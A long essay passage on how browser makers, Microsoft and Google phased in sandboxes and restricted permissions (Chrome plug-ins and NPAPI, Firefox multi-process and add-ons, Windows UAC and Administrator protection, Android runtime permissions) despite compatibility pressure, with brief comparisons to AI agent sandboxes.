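Browser makers had to decide how far to trust third-party code long before OpenClaw's developers did. In 2008 most browsers ran as one program that inherited the user's access, and people relied on plug-ins and add-ons written for that design. A plug-in, such as Flash or Java, was a separate program that showed video, games or documents inside a web page. An add-on changed the browser itself, for example by blocking advertisements or rearranging tabs. Google gave Chrome a sandbox from its first release but exempted plug-ins from it. Mozilla kept Firefox's add-ons working and postponed the architecture that a sandbox needed.

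### Chrome's split between the page and the browser

A browser constantly interprets files from strangers. A flaw in the code that decodes an image or runs a page's JavaScript can let an attacker run a program on the visitor's computer, and in a single-process browser that program can do anything the user can. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) describe how Chrome limits the damage in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. All three worked on the design while employed by Google.

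The rendering engine, or renderer, parses the HTML, decodes the images, runs the JavaScript and produces a picture of the page. Chrome starts roughly one renderer per tab and runs each in a sandbox. On Windows, the renderer gets a restricted token that fails almost every access check and is stricter than the one OpenAI later used in Codex. The browser kernel runs outside the sandbox with the user's rights. It stores passwords and cookies, connects to the network, draws the windows and opens files.

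Suppose Priya attaches her CV to a message in webmail. The renderer can't open the file itself, so the browser kernel shows the file picker. When she chooses `cv.pdf`, the kernel records that this renderer may upload that file. An attacker who has taken over the renderer can steal the CV but not a tax return in the same folder. Priya sees no extra prompt, and the email site needs no new code, because websites had always reached users' files through the browser.

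Chrome's designers required compatibility with existing sites because "a web browser is only as useful as the sites that it can render". Their implementation passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and they manually checked the 500 most popular sites and fixed the problems they found. They contrasted Chrome with stricter research browsers, such as SubOS, which isolated pages with different addresses from each other and broke many sites. Because Chrome's boundary was looser, an attacker who controlled a renderer could still act as any website and read its cookies, so the sandbox protected Priya's files better than her online accounts.

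### Plug-ins outside the sandbox

Chrome ran each plug-in in its own process, outside both the renderer and the browser kernel, and by default gave that process the user's full rights. Barth and colleagues explain that plug-in vendors expected at most one copy of their program per browser, so Chrome couldn't load a copy into every renderer. If Chrome had loaded plug-ins into the browser kernel, a plug-in crash could have taken down the whole browser.

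Chrome could still have sandboxed the separate process, but existing plug-ins used access that a sandbox would restrict. Flash could turn on the microphone and webcam, and it wrote to the disk to update itself and store its cookies. Most plug-ins connected to the browser through NPAPI, the Netscape Plug-in API, which Google's engineers later described as a thin layer of glue between the browser and a native application. Plug-ins made their other requests directly to the operating system, so Chrome could not check them.

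Chrome included an experimental switch, `--safe-plugins`, that put existing plug-ins in the sandbox. Barth and colleagues warned that it could cause instability and stop plug-ins from updating themselves. A Flash player that can't update keeps its known security holes, so sandboxing it could have made users less safe in that respect.

Like the exemptions in agent sandboxes, the plug-in exemption restored a program's full access when the program needed only part of it. Web pages could also start a plug-in without asking the user, so attackers could easily reach the exempt code.

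### What the count of past bugs measured

To estimate the sandbox's value, Barth and colleagues examined the 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They worked out which part of Chrome each one would have been in.

| Vulnerabilities | In the renderer | In the browser kernel | Unclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
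| All | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Those that let an attacker run any code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The sandbox would have limited the damage from 38 of the 54 most serious bugs, or about 70%. Of the 11 in the browser kernel, eight came from passing unchecked input to the operating system. More sandboxing wouldn't have helped with those eight, because some part of the browser has to make requests to the operating system. Barth and colleagues concluded that their design already provided most of the security benefit available from sandboxing.

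That conclusion is reasonable for the browser's own code, but the sample provides little evidence about plug-ins. It consisted of bugs that browser makers had patched, so it would normally have excluded a Flash flaw that Adobe fixed. Four of the five unclassified serious bugs involved ActiveX, the technology Internet Explorer used for plug-ins. Leaving out all five would raise the protected share to 78%, but it would also remove bugs involving the kind of code that Chrome exempted.

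Bug counts also don't predict which bugs attackers will use. In *Improving plug-in security* (Chromium Blog, June 2010), Google's security team reported a "remarkable swing" towards attacks on plug-ins and similar software. The team suggested that automatic updates and sandboxes in browsers may have caused the shift, since attackers prefer the easiest route. This explanation is plausible, but the post gives no attack counts to support it. If it is right, exempting plug-ins from Chrome's sandbox became more dangerous as Google secured the rest of the browser.

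Google reduced the risk without waiting for every vendor to rewrite its plug-in. Chrome let users disable individual plug-ins or restrict them to trusted sites. Its automatic updates included Flash, and Google was adding a PDF viewer that ran inside the sandbox. Google also planned to block some outdated plug-ins and warn users before running rare ones.

### Flash gets a new interface

In October 2008, Google said it expected to work with vendors to sandbox plug-ins "in the near future" (Chromium Blog, 2008). It began work with Adobe on a Flash sandbox in March 2010 and released a first version that December to Windows users of Chrome's early-release dev channel, according to Chromium Blog's *Rolling out a sandbox for Adobe Flash Player* (2010). Computerwoche's *Google builds stronger Flash sandbox in Chrome* reports that the sandbox reached the stable version of Chrome in March 2011.

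A stronger sandbox required a different interface. Google had developed one, PPAPI (Pepper), which kept the plug-in from depending directly on the operating system. Porting Flash to it took Google and Adobe just over two years. Chromium Blog's *The road to safer, more stable, and flashier Flash* (2012) announced that all Chrome users on Windows had the new version by August 2012, with a sandbox as strong as the one around web pages. Google also reported about 20% fewer Flash crashes. The Mac version was still unfinished.

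Chrome had therefore been available for nearly four years before Flash, its most important plug-in, got the same protection on Windows as an ordinary web page. Google kept the exemption for compatibility, because it couldn't drop a plug-in that it said 99.9% of Chrome's users relied on. How long the exemption lasted depended on how much engineering the port required. Google could justify that work for Flash because so many people used it and Adobe cooperated. The vendors of smaller plug-ins would each have needed to do a similar port.

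### Two years to remove NPAPI

Google announced in *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (September 2013) that Chrome would stop supporting NPAPI, its old plug-in interface, which Google blamed for hangs, crashes, security incidents and complicated code. Google expected to finish removing it before the end of 2014, depending on usage and feedback.

Google thought websites were ready for Chrome to drop NPAPI. NPAPI didn't work on mobile devices, and Mozilla was planning to make Firefox users click before most plug-ins could run. Only six NPAPI plug-ins had been used by more than 5% of Chrome users in the previous month. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) gives later figures for the same six. The last column gives the relative change over the whole period.

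| Plug-in | Sept 2013 | May 2014 | Oct 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% | −27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% | −20% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% | −58% |
| Facebook | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | −50% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | −79% |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | −99% |

Chrome began blocking NPAPI plug-ins in January 2014 unless the user allowed them, but it temporarily exempted the popular ones. Java wasn't exempt because Chrome was already blocking it for security reasons, according to The Next Web's *Google looks to drop Netscape Plugin API support in Chrome* (2013). The other five popular plug-ins declined while they could still run without a prompt, so the new block probably didn't cause their decline.

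Google's own Talk plug-in, used for voice and video calls, had the smallest relative decline in use. Google could replace it without waiting for another company, yet 7% of users still launched it 13 months after the announcement. VentureBeat's *Google Chrome will block all Netscape plugin API plugins in January* says overall plug-in usage fell more slowly than Google had hoped. Google moved the final removal to September 2015.

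The stages were as follows, with those for 2015 taken from Google's published schedule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | The Chrome Web Store stops accepting new apps and extensions that contain NPAPI plug-ins |
| January 2014 | Chrome 32 blocks NPAPI plug-ins by default, except the most popular |
| April 2014 | Google removes NPAPI from Chrome 35 for Linux |
| July 2014 | Chrome 37 makes the block harder for users to bypass |
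| January 2015 | The exemption for popular plug-ins ends |
| April 2015 | Chrome 42 turns NPAPI off, but advanced users and companies can turn it back on |
| September 2015 | Chrome 45 removes that option |

Google also changed some of the intermediate dates. It had planned to block updates to existing apps and extensions in the store from May 2014, but postponed the block to September so that developers could ship security fixes for old code it had not yet removed.

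Google also had to provide other ways to do what plug-ins did. The Chromium Projects' developer guide, *NPAPI deprecation*, recommends WebRTC, a browser standard for live communication, in place of the Talk and Facebook plug-ins. It recommends Encrypted Media Extensions for playing copy-protected video without a plug-in. Extensions that needed another program on the computer could exchange messages with it through a new interface. Companies could use a policy setting to keep chosen plug-ins running until the final removal.

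Chrome dropped NPAPI on Linux well before it did on other platforms. One Linux user, 7th... (2014), complained in *Chrome for Linux planning to drop NPAPI support as soon as April* about needing a second browser for Java games and protected video, and objected that Google was making the change first on its least popular platform. Google may have had technical reasons for the earlier date, but breaking plug-ins on Linux also affected far fewer people than on Windows.

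### Why Firefox couldn't exempt its add-ons

Firefox also ran plug-ins, and Mozilla separated them fairly quickly. Firefox 3.6.4 moved them into their own process in June 2010, according to Mozilla's *Electrolysis/Archive*, an early plan for splitting Firefox into several processes. Mozilla took until 2016 and 2017 to separate add-ons from web pages.

Firefox add-ons were harder to sandbox because they were part of the running browser. Mozilla had written much of Firefox in JavaScript, using XUL, a language for describing windows and menus, and XPCOM, a system that lets the browser's components call each other. Developers built add-ons with the same technologies. Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015) says add-ons had complete access to Firefox's internal workings. Some add-ons rewrote Firefox's code by searching for patterns in its text, so reformatting a function could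 break them.

An add-on might count the links on a page and show the number in the toolbar. In the old Firefox, the page and the toolbar shared a process, so the add-on could read the page's list of links and get the number immediately. Once the page moves to a separate content process, the toolbar can no longer reach the list in memory. The developer has to load a small script into the content process, have it count the links and send back a message, then update the toolbar when the message arrives. The user may have closed the tab by then, so the add-on also needs code for that case.

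Mozilla's own features had the same problem. In *Firefox Electrolysis 101*, Taubert (2011) describes the messages he used when he rewrote part of Panorama, Firefox's built-in tool for grouping tabs.

Chrome could exempt a plug-in from its sandbox and still keep the surrounding page inside. Firefox could not do the same for an add-on that expected direct access to the page, because the page would have had to return to the browser's process, which would have removed the boundary between them. Chrome avoided this problem at first because it didn't yet support extensions in 2008, as Barth and colleagues mention, so Google could design its extension system after it had separated the processes.

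### A compatibility layer that brought back the freezing

Mozilla used cross-process object wrappers, or CPOWs, to try to keep old add-ons working without developers having to change them. A CPOW stands in for an object in another process. When the link-counting add-on reads the page's links through a CPOW, Firefox sends the request to the content process, waits for the reply and returns it as if the page were still in the add-on's process.

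While a Firefox add-on waited for a reply through a cross-process object wrapper (CPOW), the rest of the browser's interface stopped too. As an illustration, suppose an add-on reads the address and text of 2,000 links one at a time, which takes 4,000 requests. If each request takes a tenth of a millisecond, the window freezes for 0.4 seconds. If the page is busy running its own script for two seconds, the first request may have to wait that long. Separate processes were meant mainly to keep a slow page from freezing the window, and an add-on that used CPOWs could undo this.

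Mozilla had predicted that problem in an early plan from 2015, which described CPOWs as a huge investment that was still slow and somewhat unreliable, and warned that some requests would fail with an error. The company planned to start withdrawing CPOWs six months after the release of multi-process Firefox. This layer had to imitate far more functions than the tunnel that carries git's connections through Claude Code's proxy, because add-ons could use almost anything inside Firefox.

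### The project from 2009 to 2016

The multi-process project, Electrolysis, began in 2009. Mozilla put it on hold in 2011 and resumed it in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla sets plan to dump Firefox add-ons, move to Chrome-like extensions* (2015).

The early plan focused on mobile Firefox and set targets of April 2010 for all browser features and July 2010 for extension compatibility and performance. The developers expected the next step, running several content processes, to be "fairly quick and painless". Their initial goals were responsiveness, stability and speed, with security as a possible later goal. Sandboxing was therefore a lower priority for Mozilla even before add-ons delayed the work it depended on.

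Desktop Firefox also needed a lot of internal work that would have been necessary even if nobody had installed an add-on. KaiRo (2011), in *Mozilla to develop a stand-alone operating system*, a comment on a news site, explains that the desktop interface had much more code than the mobile version's, and that all of it had to change to support separate processes.

Memory use also contributed to the pause, because several processes need more memory than one. Mozilla's engineers turned to making the single-process browser feel faster. After the project resumed, Mozilla's *The “Why” of Electrolysis* reported in 2016 that multi-process Firefox used 10–20% more memory, and said the first release would therefore use only one content process. Internet Explorer and Chrome had run several processes since 2008, and Safari since 2011.

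Work on Firefox's interface and add-ons restarted in early 2013, and the daily test builds had separate processes from November 2014, according to VentureBeat's *Firefox 48 arrives with multi process support*. In August 2015, Mozilla planned to release the feature to ordinary users on 15 December, but they began to receive it on 2 August 2016, more than seven months later.

Add-ons don't explain all the time between 2009 and 2016, because the pause, memory use and Mozilla's own interface code each took time too. Mozilla could fix the interface and memory problems itself, but for add-ons it either needed thousands of outside developers to rewrite their code or had to accept that their add-ons would stop working.

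### Users without add-ons first

Mozilla started with the users whose setups were least likely to break. Firefox 48 first turned on separate processes for 1% of eligible users. According to Mozilla's *Firefox 48 Release Notes / Issues / Discussions*, eligible users had no extensions, did not use a language written from right to left, and did not have accessibility mode on, which screen readers use.

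Mozilla planned to give the multi-process version of Firefox to 10% of eligible users on 15 August and to all of them a week later. It missed the second date because Firefox was crashing at start-up on some Windows machines. Mozilla linked the crashes to Websense, a maker of web-filtering software, and considered them unrelated to the new architecture. Screen-reader users had to wait because the multi-process version didn't yet support accessibility tools. In July, Mozilla had expected to add the first support in Firefox 50.

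Keeping old add-ons working meant that roughly half of Firefox's users didn't get the new multi-process architecture at first. Mozilla's *Update on Multi-Process Firefox*, from December 2016, says the feature reached about half of all users in Firefox 48, including nearly everyone without extensions. According to gHacks' *Firefox 49 will ship with multi-process architecture*, extension users were the largest group left out, and Windows XP users also had to wait. gHacks also cites a Mozilla figure that 40% of users had no add-ons, which doesn't quite match Mozilla's "about half", though the two figures may count add-ons differently.

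Mozilla then admitted extension users in groups. Firefox 49 included people with a small set of well-tested extensions, and Firefox 50 added those whose extensions had been marked as compatible by their developers. For Firefox 51, Mozilla planned to include every extension not marked as incompatible. Extensions whose developers had done nothing would then be included instead of excluded, and tests with the earlier groups made this change less risky.

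Firefox 50 also contained Mozilla's first Windows sandbox for web content. Chrome had shipped one in 2008, but it did not cover plug-ins. Mozilla described its own sandbox as early groundwork that was not yet hardened. In the same update, Mozilla claimed that separate processes made Firefox 400% more responsive, but it didn't explain how it measured this. In 2017, Firefox 54 increased the default number of content processes to four, according to Mozilla's *Firefox 54*.

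### What users and developers lost in Firefox 57

Developers could adapt many of the old add-ons to separate processes by using messages, so the move to separate processes alone didn't require Mozilla to end them all. But Mozilla wanted to keep changing Firefox's internals, and each change could break add-ons again. In August 2015 it announced that it would end support for add-ons based on XUL and XPCOM, most likely within 12 to 18 months. It did so with Firefox 57 in November 2017, about 27 months after the announcement.

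From that version, Firefox accepted only WebExtensions, which use a fixed set of functions similar to Chrome's. Mozilla can change the code behind those functions as long as the functions still give the same results. WebExtensions also have permissions, which make malicious add-ons easier for reviewers to recognise. Mozilla hoped to review new add-ons within five days, whereas a full review had sometimes taken weeks or months. Developers with a Chrome extension could use nearly the same code in Firefox.

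The fixed set left out many things that old add-ons did. Mozilla admitted in 2015 that many of these add-ons could not be built with the new system as it stood, and promised to extend it for the most popular ones. The developers of HTTPS Everywhere, an add-on that switches websites to encrypted connections, discussed the problem on the day of the announcement. Hoffman-Andrews (2015), in *Mozilla moving to new WebExtensions API*, thought they should start from their Chrome version, but that Mozilla would probably need to add functions to support one feature, SSL Observatory.

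In comments under Mozilla's announcement, users described what they feared losing. Many valued extensions that changed Firefox's interface in ways other browsers didn't allow. One user threatened to leave if NoScript, which blocks scripts on web pages, lost any of its functions. Another said their work depended on a tab add-on and planned to keep an old version of Firefox, which would eventually have stopped getting security fixes. A government contractor said their team couldn't legally send its add-ons to Mozilla, but this complaint was about a separate rule requiring Mozilla to review and sign add-ons. These were predictions made two years before the change by people upset enough to comment, so they don't measure how many functions disappeared.

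Some developers would have to rewrite their XUL add-ons twice, first to work with separate processes and then to use WebExtensions. JustOff, a developer commenting on Mozilla's 2016 post, argued that the announced end of XUL had removed the motivation for the first rewrite. Another developer, Noitidart, considered the first rewrite worthwhile, although his add-ons could no longer pass large blocks of data between processes. By announcing both changes on the same day, Mozilla was honest with developers about what was coming, but it also gave those with old add-ons a reason to stop maintaining them before Firefox 57.

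## Windows and programs that expect administrator rights

Mozilla had to win over thousands of outside developers before it could change how add-ons worked. Microsoft faced the same problem with far more programs when it released Windows Vista to the public in January 2007. It wanted programs to need the user's agreement before they could change the whole computer. Windows had offered limited accounts for years, but most people didn't use them at home, partly because many programs failed on them.

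### How administrator accounts became normal

A Windows administrator can install software for every user, change system files and turn off the firewall. A standard user can change little beyond their own files and settings. Fathi's *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's *Engineering Windows 7* blog, reported that 75% of computers had a single account with full administrator rights, excluding companies and homes with parental controls. Every computer needs an administrator, so Windows made the first account one. People also expected to control their own machines.

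The habit was older than Windows XP. Forrester's *Sudo Coming To Windows?* points out that anyone could edit the boot and configuration files in the early versions of Windows that ran on top of DOS. Later versions separated administrators from other users, but many companies gave their staff administrator rights because installing a program still required them.

Developers could therefore assume that their customers were administrators. A program might save its settings in its own folder under `C:\Program Files`, or in the machine-wide part of the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings. Both worked on an administrator's account, so a developer who tested only there had no reason to notice that the program depended on administrator rights. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a magazine article about Windows 7, describes such dependencies as often unintentional.

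On a standard account, the same program failed when it tried to save. The easiest fix for a parent or a small business was to make the user an administrator, which gave developers even less reason to test on standard accounts. It also let any malicious program the user started change the whole system.

### Two tokens for one administrator

With User Account Control (UAC), Microsoft let people keep their administrator accounts but changed the rights their programs received by default.

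Suppose Helen is the administrator of her own PC. When she signs in, Windows creates two tokens for her, one with standard user rights and one with full administrator rights. Her desktop runs with the standard user token, and the programs she starts from it inherit that token's limits.

She then opens an installer. Windows detects that it needs administrator rights and switches the screen to the secure desktop, where other programs can't imitate the prompt to trick her into agreeing. If she approves, Windows starts the installer with the full token. Her son has a standard account and no full token, so he would need an administrator to enter a password.

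Approving a program gives it full administrator rights, so an installer that only needs to add a folder to Program Files can also replace system files while it runs.

The prompt also depends on Windows detecting in advance that a program needs more rights. Programs written for XP usually didn't declare this, so Windows started them with the limited token. Many would have failed when they first tried to write to a protected folder, so Microsoft added a compatibility layer called file and registry virtualization.

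### A settings file that moves without the program noticing

Helen keeps her household accounts in Ledger, an imaginary program from 2002. It is installed in `C:\Program Files\Ledger` and saves its preferences there in `ledger.ini`. She changes the currency from pounds to euros.

Ledger tries to open `ledger.ini` for writing. Helen's limited token lets her read the file but not change it, so Windows would normally return an error. But because Ledger is a 32-bit program that doesn't declare what rights it needs, Windows copies the file to `C:\Users\Helen\AppData\Local\VirtualStore\Program Files\Ledger\ledger.ini` and sends the write there, and Ledger receives the same reply as on XP.

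When Ledger next opens the file at its old path, Windows checks the VirtualStore folder first and gives it Helen's copy, so the currency is still euros. Windows also redirects writes to the machine-wide registry to a copy in Helen's own part of it.

Unlike Claude Code's exemption for docker, the redirection gives Ledger no extra rights, so it still can't change anything in Program Files.

Redirection has odd side effects. If Helen's husband opens Ledger from his own account, he still sees pounds. That is harmless for a currency setting, but if Ledger also keeps a shared list of bills in its folder, each of them will add entries to a private copy without being warned. If Helen runs Ledger as an administrator, Windows doesn't redirect it, and her settings seem to have vanished. Windows also doesn't redirect program files such as `.exe` and `.dll`, so Ledger can't update itself this way.

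Microsoft handled other programs one at a time with shims, small corrections that Windows applies to a particular program. One kind reported the Windows version as XP to programs that otherwise wouldn't run. A popular webcam program and the updater for Microsoft's Messenger requested administrator rights at every sign-in until Microsoft shimmed them to run without those rights. While Vista was still in testing, Microsoft claimed success with a very high percentage of the programs it tried. But it had to know about a program before it could shim it, so it asked testers to report programs that needed shims.

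### What the fall from 775,312 programs measured

In Vista's first months, according to Fathi, 775,312 different programs produced UAC prompts, with an installer and the program it installs counting as two. By August 2008 the number had fallen to 168,149, a drop of 78%. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. (A session runs from sign-in to sign-out, or for 24 hours.)

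Fathi credits the decline in prompts to developers who updated their software. That is probably much of the reason, but the figures don't separate it from other causes. People install and configure most when a computer is new, as he acknowledges, so prompts would have declined somewhat even if nobody had fixed anything. A shim could also take a program off the list without any work by its developer.

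The count also misses programs like Ledger, because Windows shows no prompt when it redirects a write. It measures how many programs requested administrator rights, not how many still wrote to the wrong places.

The share of sessions with prompts fell much less than the number of programs that triggered them, partly because Windows itself accounted for about 40% of all prompts. Windows components were 17 of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts in the original Vista and 29 of the 50 after its first service pack. Microsoft had reduced some of its own prompts by then, but other developers had improved faster. By 2008, much of the annoyance therefore came from code that Microsoft could have changed without other developers' cooperation.

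### Pressure on developers, and relief from it

Virtualization made limited rights usable on computers full of old software. Without it, Helen would have had to run Ledger as an administrator every time or turn UAC off. Because Ledger runs with limited rights, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can damage her files but doesn't get control of Windows.

It also removed the complaint that Ledger's developer would otherwise have received. Prompts lead to complaints, because customers see them and ask why an accounts program needs to control the whole computer. Microsoft was therefore using one part of UAC to put pressure on developers while another part reduced that pressure. The programs that improved in Fathi's figures were the ones whose faults users could see.

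Microsoft limited virtualization to 32-bit programs that did not declare the rights they needed. Other programs had to save settings in the user's own folder. Virtualization mainly extended the life of programs that nobody was updating. Some of these no longer had a developer who could fix them, and without virtualization their users would probably have needed an administrator account. Virtualization did more harm when a developer was still selling an old program and could have fixed it in an afternoon.

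### What Windows 7 stopped asking about

Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of UAC prompts in Vista and 91% after the first service pack, close to the approval rate Anthropic later reported for Claude Code. In a Microsoft lab study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared. Fathi worried that people were approving out of habit. Some downloads triggered two prompts in a row, one from Internet Explorer and one from UAC. A redesigned prompt did much better in Microsoft's tests, where 83% of participants could explain it.

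Windows 7, released in 2009, also reduced the number of prompts. By default, it shows a prompt when a program tries to make changes to the computer, but not when the user changes Windows settings. Microsoft achieved this with auto-elevation, which gives selected Microsoft programs administrator rights without a prompt. Windows 7 also let standard users do more without a prompt, including installing updates from Windows Update and drivers that come from there or with the system, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*. Microsoft promised that Windows 7 would interrupt users 29% less often, Computerworld reported.

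Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a follow-up post on the same blog, defended the default as a choice for the many people who run one administrator account. These users would see fewer notices and could focus on those caused by other companies' software. Anyone who wanted a prompt for every change could choose a stricter setting.

Security researchers objected that an exemption for Microsoft's programs also helps malware. James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, explained in January 2026 that attackers could repurpose some of these programs to gain administrator rights silently, and that few people change the default. UAC's design made this easier because both of Helen's tokens belong to the same account, so a limited program can alter files and registry settings that a program with full rights later uses. UACMe, a public collection, lists 81 ways to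 bypass UAC. Microsoft has fixed some, but others still work on Windows 11.

Microsoft had already stopped treating UAC as a security boundary, so fixing such bypasses was a low priority. Its defence of the default is sound for mistakes and for legitimate software that requests more rights than it needs. But Forshaw's objection is much stronger when malware is already running, and he supports it with a long list of working bypass techniques.

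Auto-elevation removed prompts that came from Windows' own components, so old programs from other companies don't explain it. Microsoft could have rewritten more of those components to need fewer rights. Compatibility is a better explanation for the shared account, which let a program find the same documents and settings whether or not it was running as an administrator.

### Administrator protection and the separate account

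Microsoft announced a replacement, Administrator protection, in November 2024. Under it, an administrator works with limited rights. When she approves a program's request for more, using a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, Windows uses a hidden second account to create a token with full administrator rights. Only that program gets the token, and Windows destroys it when the program ends. Administrator protection also removes auto-elevation, so Microsoft's own programs need approval too.

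The hidden account has its own folders and its own part of the registry, which closes the route through shared files but breaks things that worked under UAC. Microsoft's developer guide *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) gives several examples.

| Action in a program with administrator rights | With UAC | With Administrator protection |
|---|---|---|
| Save a file to Documents | It goes to Helen's Documents folder | By default, it goes to the hidden account's Documents folder |
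| Open Notepad after choosing the dark theme in normal use | The theme carries over | Helen has to choose it again |
| Open Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool | Her own extensions load | Extensions installed for her account are missing |
| Start a Windows tool that used auto-elevation | No prompt | Helen has to approve it |

In Ledger's case, the same program wrote the redirected file and read it back, so nothing seemed to change. With Administrator protection, if Helen saves a report from a program with full rights, she may not find it from a program without them, because the two open different Documents folders. Microsoft asks developers to run most of a program with limited rights and request more only for the task that needs them. It calls most of the incompatibilities minor, but it doesn't support running its own Visual Studio as an administrator with Administrator protection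 on.

In May 2025 Microsoft said its goal was to turn the feature on by default "very soon". The feature first appeared, still off by default, in Microsoft's *October 28, 2025—KB5067036* (2025), the notes for an optional update. On 17 November Microsoft changed the notes to say that it would arrive at a future date. (The same update fixed a problem with ordinary UAC, which had been showing unexpected prompts for programs such as AutoCAD after a security update in August.)

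Google Project Zero attributed the withdrawal to an "application compatibility issue". Microsoft called it a reliability issue in January 2026 and said it had disabled the feature for both the public and testers of early Windows versions. Neither description identifies the programs affected. Forshaw had found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently despite the new protection. Microsoft fixed them all, and he thought the withdrawal was unlikely to be related. He had known about one of the nine, a weakness in UAC, for years, but it became practical to exploit only under the new design.

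Microsoft resumed the rollout with *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), ten months after the first attempt. If Google's description is right, compatibility caused most of that delay. Microsoft warns in *Administrator protection* (2026) that some programs expect administrator rights to be always present, and says it is helping developers adapt. This may also be why the feature is still off by default, though Microsoft doesn't give it as the reason.

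Windows 11 version 26H2, which Microsoft began releasing in autumn 2026, didn't change the default. According to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026), companies can turn the feature on through their management tools, but the switch for everyone else is still in testing. The feature covers the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions, but not yet Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops.

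In May 2025 Microsoft said that the separate account made elevation a security boundary, but in the August 2026 notes it no longer classifies Administrator protection as a formal security boundary. It fixed Forshaw's nine bypasses while it still intended the feature to be one. After Microsoft stopped classifying UAC as a security boundary, some UAC bypasses stayed open for years.

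## Android and the Mac App Store: deadlines for restricted apps

Microsoft could encourage developers to write programs that worked with limited rights, but it couldn't stop them from selling programs that didn't. Google and Apple each ran an app store and could refuse apps that didn't comply with a new restriction. Google waited three years before using that power to enforce a new permission system on Android. Apple announced a sandbox requirement for the Mac App Store and then postponed it three times.

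### Two torch apps on Android 6.0

Android keeps apps apart from each other, so an app needs permission to use things like the camera or the contact list. AgentBound's manifests for MCP servers are partly based on these permissions. Before Android 6.0 (October 2015), users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions when they installed it. Android 6.0 had apps request each sensitive permission while running instead of at installation, and users could refuse one and keep using the app.

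Older apps weren't written to handle a refused permission and might have crashed. Android avoided this by using each app's target version, a number in its package that declares which version of Android the developer wrote it for. If the phone runs a newer version, Android imitates many of the older version's behaviours. Apps that targeted Android 5.1 or earlier therefore kept the install-time permission list even on Android 6.0, and their developers could keep releasing updates without raising the target.

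Suppose Nadia has an Android 6.0 phone and tries two imaginary torch apps, Beam and Lantern. Both need the camera for its flash, but they also request her contacts, which a torch doesn't need. Beam's developer has updated the app to target Android 6.0, so Nadia can install it without granting any permissions. She allows the camera when she first turns on the light and refuses access to her contacts. The light still works because the developer wrote code to handle that refusal.

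Lantern's developer has left the target at Android 5.1, so Nadia has to accept both permissions or do without the app. If she accepts, Lantern can copy her contacts as soon as she opens it. Android 6.0 lets users withdraw a permission from any app later, according to Android documentation in a repository of the e Foundation, but Lantern may already have her contacts by the time she finds the setting.

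Codename One, which makes app-building tools, tested the same contacts app with both targets. With the old target, the contacts appeared immediately. When the company changed only the target, Android showed a permission request first.

Raising the target was also hard to undo. When Mozilla raised it in a test version of Firefox for Android, existing installations kept their permissions, but new ones on Android 6.0 started with none. Android then blocked replacing that version with one that had the older target.

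### Outdated targets in 1.2 million apps

Mutchler, Safaei and colleagues (2016), in *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps*, collected 1,232,696 free apps from Google Play in five batches between 2012 and 2015 and read the target Android version from each app's package. They measured how outdated each app was by counting the days between the release of its target version and the release of the newest Android version. They did this for both the day they collected the app and the day its developer uploaded it, because an abandoned app gets more outdated without any decision by its developer.

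The last batch contained 60,086 apps from December 2015.

| Measure | All apps | Apps with at least a million installations |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted an outdated version | 93% | 88% |
| Mean days out of date when collected | 686 | 607 |
| Mean days out of date when uploaded | 536 | 493 |

Of the apps in the batch, 79% were already out of date when their developers uploaded them, so abandoned apps account for only part of the problem.

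The 93% figure partly reflects timing, because Android 6.0 was only two months old. In the batches collected seven and nine months after a release, more than 20% of apps targeted the newest version. The figure also doesn't measure how many apps were dangerous. Mutchler and colleagues examined seven earlier security changes that Android switched off for apps targeting older versions, and 54% of the apps targeted a version old enough to miss at least one. One of the changes addressed a flaw that let a malicious app run its own code inside another, and they showed that 0.5% of all apps were exploitable through it. For the other six changes, they could show only a higher risk.

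A flaw published in 2012 is their best example of how an optional fix leaves apps exposed. It let a malicious web page displayed inside an app run code with that app's access. Android 4.2 fixed it, but only for apps that targeted 4.2 or later. In the December 2015 batch, half the apps used the affected feature, and 15% of those, or 7.5% of all apps, targeted older versions. By then Android 4.4 had blocked the attack for every app, whatever version it targeted.

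Mutchler and colleagues conclude that Google should consider making all security changes compulsory. Fewer than 1% of devices ran Android 6.0 nearly four months after its release, so developers would have time to adapt before most users noticed a problem. This is a good argument for a fix like the one in Android 4.4, which blocked a function that few legitimate apps needed. It is weaker for runtime permissions, because they required changes to any app that used contacts, location or the camera, and extra time doesn't help if nobody maintains the app.

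### Developers who gained by waiting

*Intra-Library Collusion* (2017) found that about 60% of the Google Play apps it studied still targeted Android versions that predated runtime permissions. Developers had updated roughly 64% of those apps since Android 6.0 introduced runtime permissions, but without adopting them.

Some developers probably wanted to avoid extra work, but others earned money from users' data and could lose some of it if users refused permissions. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), 157 participants accepted 84% of permission requests over six weeks, so an app that switched could expect users to refuse about one request in six.

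Mayya and Viswanathan (2025) looked for this motive in *Delaying Informed Consent*. They installed 13,691 popular apps on simulated phones and recorded when each one moved to Android 6.0's rules. Apps that showed advertising and requested more permissions than they needed were more likely to delay. Viswanathan told the University of Maryland that she and Mayya had expected to find operational reasons instead.

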